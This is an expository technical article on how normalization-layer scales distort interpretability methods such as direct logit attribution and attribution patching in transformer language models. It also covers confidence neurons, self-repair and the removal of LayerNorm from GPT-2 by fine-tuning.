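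The same paper ranks the rescaling as the least serious of three errors for early heads. The other two are that later attention heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and that later MLPs can turn it into something else. Even an accurately computed direct effect omits both. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects in DeepMind's Chinchilla model on multiple-choice questions. For the 45 components with the largest direct effects, the two measures were only loosely correlated, and the top two components had much smaller total effects than direct effects.

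### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures the total effect. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one detail, a clean one and a corrupted one, and a metric $f$ such as the difference between two logits. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, but one activation $a$ takes the value it had on the clean prompt:

$$\Delta=f\big(s_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a(s_{\text{clean}})\big)-f(s_{\text{corr}}).$$

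The model then recomputes everything after $a$, including the scales and attention weights. Each activation needs its own run, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\nabla_a f(s_{\text{corr}})^\top\big(a(s_{\text{clean}})-a(s_{\text{corr}})\big).$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every activation with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates a 30,000-fold saving in compute when testing each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. An ordinary backward pass uses the full Jacobian of every normalization, so attribution patching accounts for changes in the scale to first order, while direct logit attribution holds the scale fixed.

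Nanda tested the method in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The estimates agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of attention heads, their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and the outputs of most whole layers. They were poor for the entire residual stream and for the first MLP. Nanda suspects that this MLP works mainly as an extension of the token embedding, where changing a name is a jump between discrete values and a linear approximation is unlikely to be accurate.

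He had expected patches to the stream near the last layer to work almost perfectly, because little computation remains after it. He blames LayerNorm for their failure. The missing radial response does little harm for a small patch, which is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, but it does more harm when a patch replaces the whole stream.

The two-coordinate layer shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose a patch replaces $(3,4)$ with $(-4,3)$, a perpendicular vector of the same length. The output changes from $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, but the full Jacobian predicts $(-0.2,\,1.4)$, the sum of the old and new outputs. Removing the old vector is a radial change, so the Jacobian maps it to zero and the old output stays in the prediction.

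Nanda suggests holding the scales constant during the backward pass, which gives the exact answer in this case because the scales don't change. He considers this principled only if normalization isn't a meaningful part of the model's computation.

Kramár and colleagues worked out when the suggestion helps. Choose units in which the current vector is $(1,0)$, and let the replacement be $(p,q)$ with length $\ell=\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$. For a model that consists of a single normalization, the errors are

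$$\epsilon_{\text{full}}=\sqrt{2+q^2-\frac{2(p+q^2)}{\ell}},\qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}=|\ell-1| .$$

The frozen-scale error depends only on the replacement's length. Writing $\theta$ for the angle between the two vectors, the difference of the squares simplifies to

$$\epsilon_{\text{full}}^2-\epsilon_{\text{frozen}}^2=(1-p)\,(1+p-2\cos\theta).$$

For $p<1$, freezing the scale is therefore more accurate when $\cos\theta<(1+p)/2$. Deleting $(0,4)$ from $(3,4)$ meets this condition because the cosine is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.68. Replacing $(0,4)$ with $(0,3.5)$ does not, because the cosine is 0.998 and the threshold is 0.96. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing should help with patches to the whole stream when the two vectors have similar lengths but different directions, and that it will mostly hurt for small components. They did not test this in a language model.

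### What AtP\* repaired

They tested small components (single neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads) in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched in the opposite direction to Nanda, putting values from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. They wanted to find the components with the largest true effects with as few forward passes as possible. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, but it missed some important components for two reasons.

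The first is saturated attention. When only one key changes, an attention weight is an S-shaped function of that key's score. At a score of 8, measured relative to the other tokens, the weight is 0.9997 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, while the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.003. The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

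$$\hat I=\big(A_{\text{patched}}-A_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial A},$$

where $A$ is the vector of attention weights for one query. For a key, the estimate adds this quantity over all the queries that can attend to it. Doing so for every query and key costs less than two extra forward passes.

The second reason is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks ten times less important than it is. Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs a separate backward pass for each of the $L$ layers, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

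$$\hat c=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}\big| .$$

Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct effect, so the component appears in the ranking. Of the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

Attribution patching with both remedies is called AtP\*. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from recomputing attention. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. They evaluated how well the estimates rank components, with exact patching as a second step for the top candidates, so the results don't show how close the estimated magnitudes are to the true ones.

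Neither remedy changes how the gradient handles normalization. Normalization may not be the main obstacle even for whole-stream patches, since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in models without LayerNorm.

### Frozen scales in attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the same approximation to the whole network. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called "features", are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the active features, with an edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ it directly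 influences.

To make the edges linear, they hold the attention patterns and the normalization scales at the values from the original run. The weight of an edge is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell}\big(w^{\,\ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^\top J^{\text{frozen}}_{\ell\to t}\;w_{\text{enc},t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $w^{\,\ell}_{\text{dec},s}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $w_{\text{enc},t}$ is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J^{\text{frozen}}_{\ell\to t}$ carries a gradient at the target's layer and position back to layer $\ell$ at the source's position, along paths through skip connections and attention heads. Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. When they are included, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation threshold, which would not hold with the full Jacobian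 of each normalization.

The edges leave out any influence that a feature has by changing an attention pattern or a scale. A feature that lengthens the stream at some token weakens everything else the next branch reads at that token, but the graph has no edge for this. (Some components act on the output almost entirely in this way.)

The omission matters most when researchers use the graph to predict interventions. Multiplying the component $(0,4)$ by ten changes the stream to $(3,40)$. The true output is then about $(0.07,\,1.00)$, while a layer with a frozen scale returns $(0.6,\,8)$. The frozen layer's output can be arbitrarily long, and the excess can grow as it passes through further layers.

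Ameisen and colleagues saw this kind of pattern when they perturbed features in the original model and in its linearized replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over layers, and the magnitudes diverged far more than the directions. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the cause, but they don't report a test that restores only those. The graphs were still informative about relative strength within the original model, where the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

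In a follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also explain the attention patterns. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into terms for pairs of features, one at each token. Where a normalization precedes the query and key projections, they first apply a linearized version of it to each feature vector. The linearization must keep the scale fixed for the terms to add up to the score, because the full Jacobian would map the stream as a whole to almost zero. The method therefore still omits the effect a feature has on attention by changing the scale. A feature that raises the scale at the query token shrinks the part of every score that depends on the stream there, which tends to spread attention more evenly.

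### Integrating the Jacobian along a path

Averaging the full Jacobian over the whole change, as integrated gradients do, avoids the errors of both estimates:

$$N(x)-N(x-c)=\int_0^1 J_N\big(x-c+\alpha c\big)\,c\;d\alpha .$$

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, use such an integral to divide the change across a block between attention and the MLP. They treat the block as adding an attention output $o$ and an MLP output $m$ to a stream vector $h$ and then normalizing the sum. Attention receives

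$$\Delta h^{\text{attn}}=\int_0^1 J_N\big(h+\alpha(o+m)\big)\,o\;d\alpha ,$$

and the MLP receives the same integral with $m$ in place of the final $o$. The two shares add up exactly to $N(h+o+m)-N(h)$. Neither is the effect of deleting that branch alone, because the path introduces both branches together.

In practice, they evaluate the Jacobian at $\alpha=0$, $0.5$ and $1$ and combine the results using Simpson's rule, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. For deleting $(0,4)$ from $(3,4)$, this gives $(-0.405,\,0.782)$, while the true effect is $(-0.4,\,0.8)$. The error is about a twentieth of the error from freezing the scale.

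Jeong and colleagues also compute the estimate from the Jacobian at $\alpha=1$ alone and divide its distance from the three-point result by the size of that result. In the example this ratio is 0.56. A researcher can use it to judge how far to distrust a single gradient without running the model again. Jeong and colleagues use the ratio as one of several inputs to a small network that detects unreliable answers, so their results don't show how accurate the integral is for individual components.

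Three points are too few when the path passes close to zero, where the slope changes fast. Suppose a deletion takes the vector from $(1,0)$ to $(0.1,\,0.1)$. The output changes by $(-0.293,\,0.707)$, but the three-point estimate is $(-0.609,\,0.824)$. More points would fix the estimate, but for the final normalization alone, subtracting one output from the other is simpler and exact. The integral is worth computing when a researcher wants to divide one change among several components so that the parts add up to the whole change.

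Integrating through the rest of the network is harder, and freezing the scale can work better there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two approaches in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". The first method was integrated gradients over 10 steps, with each activation's value on a contrasting prompt as the baseline. The second, RelP, used a single backward pass with essentially the same rules as LibraGrad, including frozen RMSNorm scales. They ranked the components by each method, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values.

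In almost every setting, RelP found smaller sets that preserved the model's behaviour, and about 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough to preserve it. The exception was features learned from the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement. Arora and colleagues note that integrated gradients are noisy in deep models. RelP also treats attention and the MLPs differently, so its advantage can't be attributed to the frozen scale alone.

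## Effects that act only through the scale

Suppose a component adds a vector $v$ to the final residual stream, and the unembedding maps $v$ to zero. The frozen-scale Jacobian then predicts no effect on the logits. But in the real model, $v$ changes the length of the stream, so the final normalization divides the stream by a different number. Some neurons in trained language models work mainly in this way, adjusting how confident a prediction is.

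### A change of temperature

Take RMSNorm with its gain folded into $W_U$ and $\varepsilon=0$. The logits are $z=W_Ux/r$. Since $W_Uv=0$, only the projection term of the full Jacobian contributes to the change in the logits:

$$W_U\,\frac1r\,(I-uu^\top)\,v=-\frac{(u^\top v)}{r}\,W_Uu=-\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert x\rVert}\,z .$$

Every logit shrinks or grows by the same proportion. This is equivalent to changing the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The exact temperature, for a change of any size, is

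$$T=\frac{\lVert x+v\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the words stays the same. (LayerNorm behaves in the same way, with the centred vector in place of $x$. Its bias adds a constant to each logit that the scale doesn't affect, so the ranking can occasionally change.)

If $v$ is perpendicular to the stream, $u^\top v=0$ and the first-order effect vanishes. The temperature is then about $1+\lVert v\rVert^2/(2\lVert x\rVert^2)$, so the remaining effect is second-order and always lowers confidence. An active neuron has already added some of its output vector to the stream, so increasing its activation further usually has a first-order effect.

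For an example with three logits, drop the factor $\sqrt d$ again, so that the layer divides by the vector's length. The stream is $(6,3,0,2)$, with length 7. The unembedding multiplies each of the first three normalized coordinates by 7 to give the logits of three words, and it ignores the fourth coordinate. Changing only the fourth coordinate gives:

| Fourth coordinate | Length | Logits | Probabilities |
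|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.71 | (6.26, 3.13, 0) | 95.6%, 4.2%, 0.2% |
| 2 (the original) | 7 | (6, 3, 0) | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% |
| 6 | 9 | (4.67, 2.33, 0) | 90.4%, 8.8%, 0.8% |
| 22 | 23 | (1.83, 0.91, 0) | 64.0%, 25.7%, 10.3% |

With the scale frozen at 7, the logits would be $(6,3,0)$ in every row. When the fourth coordinate rises from 2 to 2.1, the full Jacobian predicts that the logits will shrink by 0.41%, and they actually shrink by 0.42%. When it rises from 2 to 6, the Jacobian predicts 16%, but the logits shrink by 22%. The prediction is too low because most of this larger change is perpendicular to the stream, and the first-order term misses that part. If the fourth coordinate starts at 0, the change is entirely perpendicular. Adding 1 then shrinks the logits by 1.1%, and adding 2 shrinks them by 4.2%, about four times as much.

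### How researchers found confidence neurons

A neuron in the final MLP adds its activation times a fixed output vector $w$ to the stream. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2 whose output vectors were unusually long but barely affected the logits. They called these entropy neurons (also known as confidence neurons) because the neurons changed the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they operate.

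To find the neurons, they calculated the cosine between $w$ and the readout vector $q_t$ of each vocabulary entry $t$, and then took the variance over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\cos(w,q_t)\big].$$

A low value means that the neuron shifts all the logits by roughly the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities. The six neurons selected in GPT-2 Small combine a low value with a long output vector. Training with weight decay penalizes long vectors, so these neurons probably reduced the loss in some way other than by shifting particular logits.

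GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, so it could preserve every direction. But its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. All six neurons write almost exclusively into this near-null space.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested the route with two ablations. In both, they replaced a neuron's activation with its mean over a dataset and recorded the average absolute change in the loss, using 25,600 tokens of web text for GPT-2 Small. The first ablation recomputed the final scale, while the second held it at its original value. Writing $E_{\text{free}}$ and $E_{\text{fixed}}$ for the two results, they used

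$$1-\frac{E_{\text{fixed}}}{E_{\text{free}}}$$

as the fraction of the neuron's effect that passes through the scale.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For the six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The fraction removed was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These fractions are not exact shares of the effect, because averages of absolute changes don't add up when the two routes change the loss in opposite directions. The comparison with random neurons is still strong evidence that the scale matters. As further evidence, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating such neurons has no effect on GPT-2 Medium once its scales are constants.

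It is unclear why the strength varies between models, though dropout may contribute. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller singular values in its unembedding, especially among the last ten or so, and therefore a more distinct near-null space. They didn't test whether dropout also produces more confidence neurons.

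### What the neurons do with confidence

The strongest case study is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens where the model had been right and rose by more where it had been confidently wrong, so the neuron works as a hedge. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this mistake.

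The neuron is especially active in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the model predicts the next token with high confidence using induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Capping the neuron's activation during the repeat reduced the entropy by up to 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was up to 20%.

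They also traced the neuron's activity back to the induction heads. The neuron's average activation on the repeated half was about 9. It fell to about 4 when they forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, but only to about 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, and less to which token the head is copying.

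Models can also change confidence without using the scale. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from overall word frequencies. A frozen-scale analysis can detect these neurons because they act on the logits directly.

### Later work on larger models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for confidence neurons in models including Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a large part of their output in the near-null space. Unlike the original selection rule, theirs did not require long output vectors. In Llama-3-8B the selected neurons had shorter output vectors than the others, so the original rule would probably have missed them.

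They then gave the models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". An answer can follow the prompt, follow what the model learned in training, or do neither. In Phi-1.5, setting 12 confidence neurons to their average values changed 2.5% of the answers in the "neither" group into answers copied from the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had followed the training data, only 0.4% changed into copies, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The paper highlights shifts towards copying of 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B.

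These changes are difficult to explain through temperature, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and a uniform rescaling of the logits can't change which token that is. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no bias, so its changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. The experiment shows that the neurons affect copying, but it doesn't show that they do so through the scale.

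*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that chat models and other post-trained models have largely the same confidence neurons as their base models, with similar output weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ from their base models in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether post-training changes how strongly the neurons activate.

### The near-null space also has a direct effect

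A direction with a small singular value moves the logits little on average over the whole vocabulary, but it could still separate the few probable words that the prediction mostly depends on. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average over other texts. Xu held the scale fixed, so the replacement could affect the output only by the direct route. Compared with random changes of the same length, the replacement moved the logits less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. It also changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, while the random changes did so in 10% to 29%.

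This happens because the leading candidates differ more along these directions than the vocabulary as a whole does. If "cup" and "glass" are both likely, a small change in the difference between their logits can decide the prediction, even though the other logits barely change.

Xu also recomputed the scale, which adds a temperature change to the direct effect. To separate the two, Xu removed the part of the logit change parallel to the original logits. In every model, the remaining effect on the prediction was still larger than for random changes, so a temperature change does not account for the whole effect.

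This qualifies the account of confidence neurons but doesn't contradict it. Xu's bottom 5% would include 38 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions, about three times as many as its near-null space. The average squared singular value in Xu's group is also still 31% to 41% of the overall average. Two directions in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B are much closer to a true null space because the final gain is almost zero on a few coordinates, much like the small gains on outlier dimensions. A change along one of these directions can reach the logits only through the scale. When Xu excluded them, the direct effect per unit length rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times the random effect in Qwen3-8B.

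### Self-repair through a smaller scale

When researchers delete an attention head, the logit of the correct word often falls by less than the head had appeared to contribute, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that the final normalization causes some of this without any other component changing its output. The more obvious explanation, that later heads and MLPs compensate, can therefore account for at most part of it.

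Let $z$ be the correct word's original logit, and let $a$ be the change that direct logit attribution predicts when the head's output is replaced. (Rushing and Nanda call this the change in direct effect, but they calculate it with the original scale.) If the scale goes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and nothing else changes, rearranging the earlier error formula for direct logit attribution gives the actual change:

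$$\Delta z=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)z+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,a .$$

A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes $\sigma'$ smaller than $\sigma$. The first term then enlarges what is left. The same formula holds for the difference between two logits. Suppose the correct word's logit exceeds a rival's by 10, the head contributed 0.5 of that lead, and the scale shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma'=1.02$. Removing the head changes the lead by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in the scale offsets more than a third of the effect of removing the head.

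The smaller scale only helps a word that is already ahead. If the correct word had trailed by 10, the smaller scale would have widened the gap, for a total change of $-0.71$. In this sense "repair" is a misleading name, because the mechanism magnifies whatever prediction remains.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale after ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% to which the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Most of the ratios $\sigma/\sigma'$ were within a few percent of 1.

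In Pythia, attention and the MLP in the same layer read the same input, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Any self-repair after removing such a head must therefore come from the scale. Setting one such head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even where the head had been supporting that word.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that the scale accounts for around 30% of self-repair across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLPs from the total repair, attributed the remainder to normalization, and divided it by the head's original contribution rather than the total repair. Because the ratios were often extreme, they limited each to between 0% and 100% before averaging over the tokens where the head contributed most. They note that the result could partly mean that the scale's repair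 exceeds the head's whole contribution in 30% of cases. The result shows that the scale contributes to self-repair in many layers, but the 30% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

Unlike the hedging of confidence neurons, this kind of self-repair is probably a side effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute it to the way ablations change the length of the residual stream, and they suggest either freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing is reasonable when measuring a head's direct contribution to a particular word's logit, but it would be a mistake when studying a confidence neuron because it would remove most of the neuron's effect.

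### Normalization as a general nonlinearity

Besides changing the temperature, a normalization layer can replace the activation function in a small network, as *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022) showed. The demonstrations apply a linear map and a shift, then the core operation $x/\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$. Two basic effects are easiest to see on points $(p,q)$ on a circle of radius 1.

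Stretching multiplies the first coordinate by a constant before normalizing. With a factor of 5, the point $(0.5,\,0.87)$ becomes $(2.5,\,0.87)$, which normalizes to $(0.94,\,0.33)$. Most points end up with a first coordinate near $-1$ or $1$, so the layer approximately extracts the sign of the original first coordinate. Winsor's example is turning a continuous temperature reading into "hot" or "cold".

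Folding adds a constant instead. Adding 2 to the first coordinate and then rescaling to unit length sends both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, while $(0,1)$ goes to $(0.89,\,0.45)$. Both extremes land on the same point and the points between them land elsewhere, much as with an absolute value. This could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones.

Winsor trained a network three neurons wide, with two normalizations as its only nonlinear steps, to separate two interlocking spirals. A deeper version made the classes almost linearly separable on a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. The post also mentions that a LayerNorm network can learn to recognize handwritten digits, but gives no accuracy figure.

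In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues proved more generally that for any $m$ examples with any assignment of labels, some network of linear maps and LayerNorms classifies all of them correctly. The network needs only three neurons per layer and a number of LayerNorms that grows at most in proportion to $m$. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

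None of these results shows that language models use normalization for stretching or folding. Transformers already have attention and MLP activation functions for nonlinear computation, so they may gain little from also using the scale for it. A commenter on Winsor's post wrote that little was known about full-scale models and recalled only possible examples in smaller ones. The evidence from trained language models is much stronger for confidence regulation, where researchers have identified particular neurons and removed much of their effect by fixing the scale.

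Strongly stretching or folding a feature also requires an input in which that feature makes up much of the vector's length. If a feature has size $s$ and the rest of the vector has length $R$, normalization turns the feature into a multiple of $s/\sqrt{s^2+R^2}$. When $s$ is a tenth of $R$, this differs from the linear function $s/R$ by only 0.5%. The features in Winsor's two- and three-dimensional examples are large enough relative to the whole vector. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, an ordinary feature usually isn't, although an outlier dimension or a massive activation can be.

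## Removing the input-dependent scale from a trained model

The methods described so far fix the scale only during analysis. A researcher can also build a fixed scale into the model itself by giving each normalization layer one scale for all inputs and continuing training until the model works again. This produces an LN-free model.

### What a constant scale does to the Jacobian

With a constant $\bar\sigma$ in place of the input's own standard deviation, LayerNorm and its Jacobian become

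$$\bar N(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{Px}{\bar\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \bar J=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\,P .$$

With the scale fixed, the layer's Jacobian is the same matrix for every token of every text, and it no longer contains the radial projection. Since the layer is now affine, this matrix predicts its response to changes of any size. The frozen-scale Jacobian has a similar form, but it uses each token's own scale and isn't the derivative of the model that produced that scale.

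The drawback of a constant scale is that the output depends on the length of the input. LayerNorm maps $(3,1,-1,1)$ and the ten times longer $(30,10,-10,10)$ to the same output, $(1.414,0,-1.414,0)$. With a constant scale of 2, the outputs are $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(10,0,-10,0)$. LayerNorm's Jacobian is ten times smaller at the longer vector, while the constant-scale Jacobian is $P/2$ at both. A radial change of $(0.1,0,-0.1,0)$, which LayerNorm removes, becomes $(0.05,0,-0.05,0)$ with the constant scale.

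Once the scale no longer depends on the input, the whole layer can usually be folded into the neighbouring weights, as with batch normalization. GPT-2's final normalization is an exception because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so folding the gain into it would also change the embeddings.

### The first removal, in GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, was the first to remove the input-dependent scale from a widely studied language model. Earlier transformers without LayerNorm were tiny, such as Nabeshima's four-layer TinyModel. Removing all the scales from GPT-2 Small at once broke the model irreparably, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. When the scales were removed one at a time, with some training in between, the loss jumped after each removal but then recovered.

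The first token and the end-of-text marker needed a separate constant, because their scales are much larger than those of other tokens. Heimersheim removed these special cases at the end. The procedure took two hours on one GPU and used about 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

The best LN-free model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The control is a fairer baseline than the original GPT-2 Small, which scored 3.095, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves any model's score there. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, the LN-free model's loss was 0.05 higher than the control's. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a gap of this size corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

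He published the model in a form that ordinary GPT-2 software can run, by setting $\varepsilon$ to $10^{12}$ and multiplying the gains by a million to compensate. The variance is negligible next to this $\varepsilon$, so the standard LayerNorm code divides every vector by almost the same number.

### The protocol for larger models

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. Heimersheim had computed the constants before training began. In the larger models, the scales had drifted by the time a layer's turn came, and the mismatch appeared to cause exploding gradients. The revised protocol therefore keeps a running average of each scale and works as follows:

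1. Fine-tune briefly with every LayerNorm active.
2. Replace the scale before the first layer's MLP with its running average. Train for a few steps, then do the same in the next layer, and so on to the top.
3. Go through the layers again, replacing the scale for the queries and keys. The values still use the true scale.
4. Go through them once more for the values, with longer gaps in the smaller and larger models alike.
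5. Replace the final scale and continue training until the loss settles.

An auxiliary loss, added to the usual one, penalizes differences between the final LayerNorm's scale at the first position and its scale at other positions, so that a single constant fits all tokens better.

The schedules for the smallest and largest models were:

| Scale replaced | GPT-2 Small (training steps) | GPT-2 XL (training steps) |
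|---|---|---|
| Before the MLPs | 20–42 | 50–238 |
| Before queries and keys | 44–66 | 242–430 |
| Before values | 68–101 | 434–716 |
| Final | 104 | 722 |
| Released model | 300 | 800 |

Each step uses about half a million tokens. GPT-2 XL needed about 2.6 times as much data as GPT-2 Small, although it has more than 12 times as many parameters.

The order of removal comes from trial and error. Heimersheim found that removing the final LayerNorm first caused a much larger jump in the loss than removing it last. In both studies, the values were the most sensitive to the removal. A plausible reason is that attention weights always sum to one, so a wrong scale in the queries and keys can only redistribute attention, while a wrong scale in the values changes the length of what the head writes to the residual stream. If the first token's vector is ten times the length that the constant is based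 on, every head that attends to it copies a value ten times too long.

Training remained unstable. Gradients sometimes grew over several steps and sometimes exploded in a single step, most often while the value scales were being replaced. Some runs never recovered. An early version without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models. Baroni and colleagues also had to retune the learning rate and batch size for GPT-2 Large and XL.

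### The remaining loss gap

The main comparison uses a sample of the Pile from which Baroni and colleagues removed every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText. Lower losses are better:

| Model | Control | LN-free | Gap to control | Gap to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
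| XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Most of the gap between GPT-2 Large and its LN-free version comes from fine-tuning, because the control got worse by 0.073 with its LayerNorms intact. Comparing the LN-free model with the control is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of removing LayerNorm. On OpenWebText, the LN-free models were worse than the controls by 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025 for the four sizes. These gaps are small, but the LN-free model is worse in all eight comparisons.

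On the unfiltered Pile sample, the LN-free GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this difference. The median and 99.9th percentile were close to those of the original model. In each of the three sequences, the high losses began at a form feed, tab or line break, in a combination that the fine-tuning data did not contain. In one, a piece of program code, the loss passed 50 at an early tab, later reached 600,000 at a single token, and stayed in the tens or hundreds of thousands for most of the tokens that followed.

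A model that gives every vocabulary entry the same probability has a loss of 10.8. For the loss to reach hundreds of thousands, the correct token's logit must be that far below another token's. A final LayerNorm makes this impossible in practice, because it limits each logit, apart from a constant, to $\sqrt d=40$ times the length of that entry's readout vector. With constant scales, a vector that becomes abnormally long in one layer enters the next at full length, and later tokens can attend to it. This would explain why the failure spread through the rest of the text.

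### Attribution in LN-free models

The error of direct logit attribution contains the factor $1-\sigma(x-c)/\sigma(x)$, which is zero when the scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues measured an error of 0.00% in the LN-free GPT-2 Small, compared with 49% in the unmodified model. The zero follows from the formula, so the measurement mainly confirms that the removal was complete. With a constant scale, a head's direct effects can be added up exactly, and deleting a head can no longer enlarge the remaining logits by shrinking the final scale. Effects that pass through later layers are as hard to estimate as before.

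The attribution patching result was surprising. Nanda suspected that LayerNorm was the main reason for the poor estimates when a patch replaces the whole residual stream. If so, a model without LayerNorm should give much better estimates.

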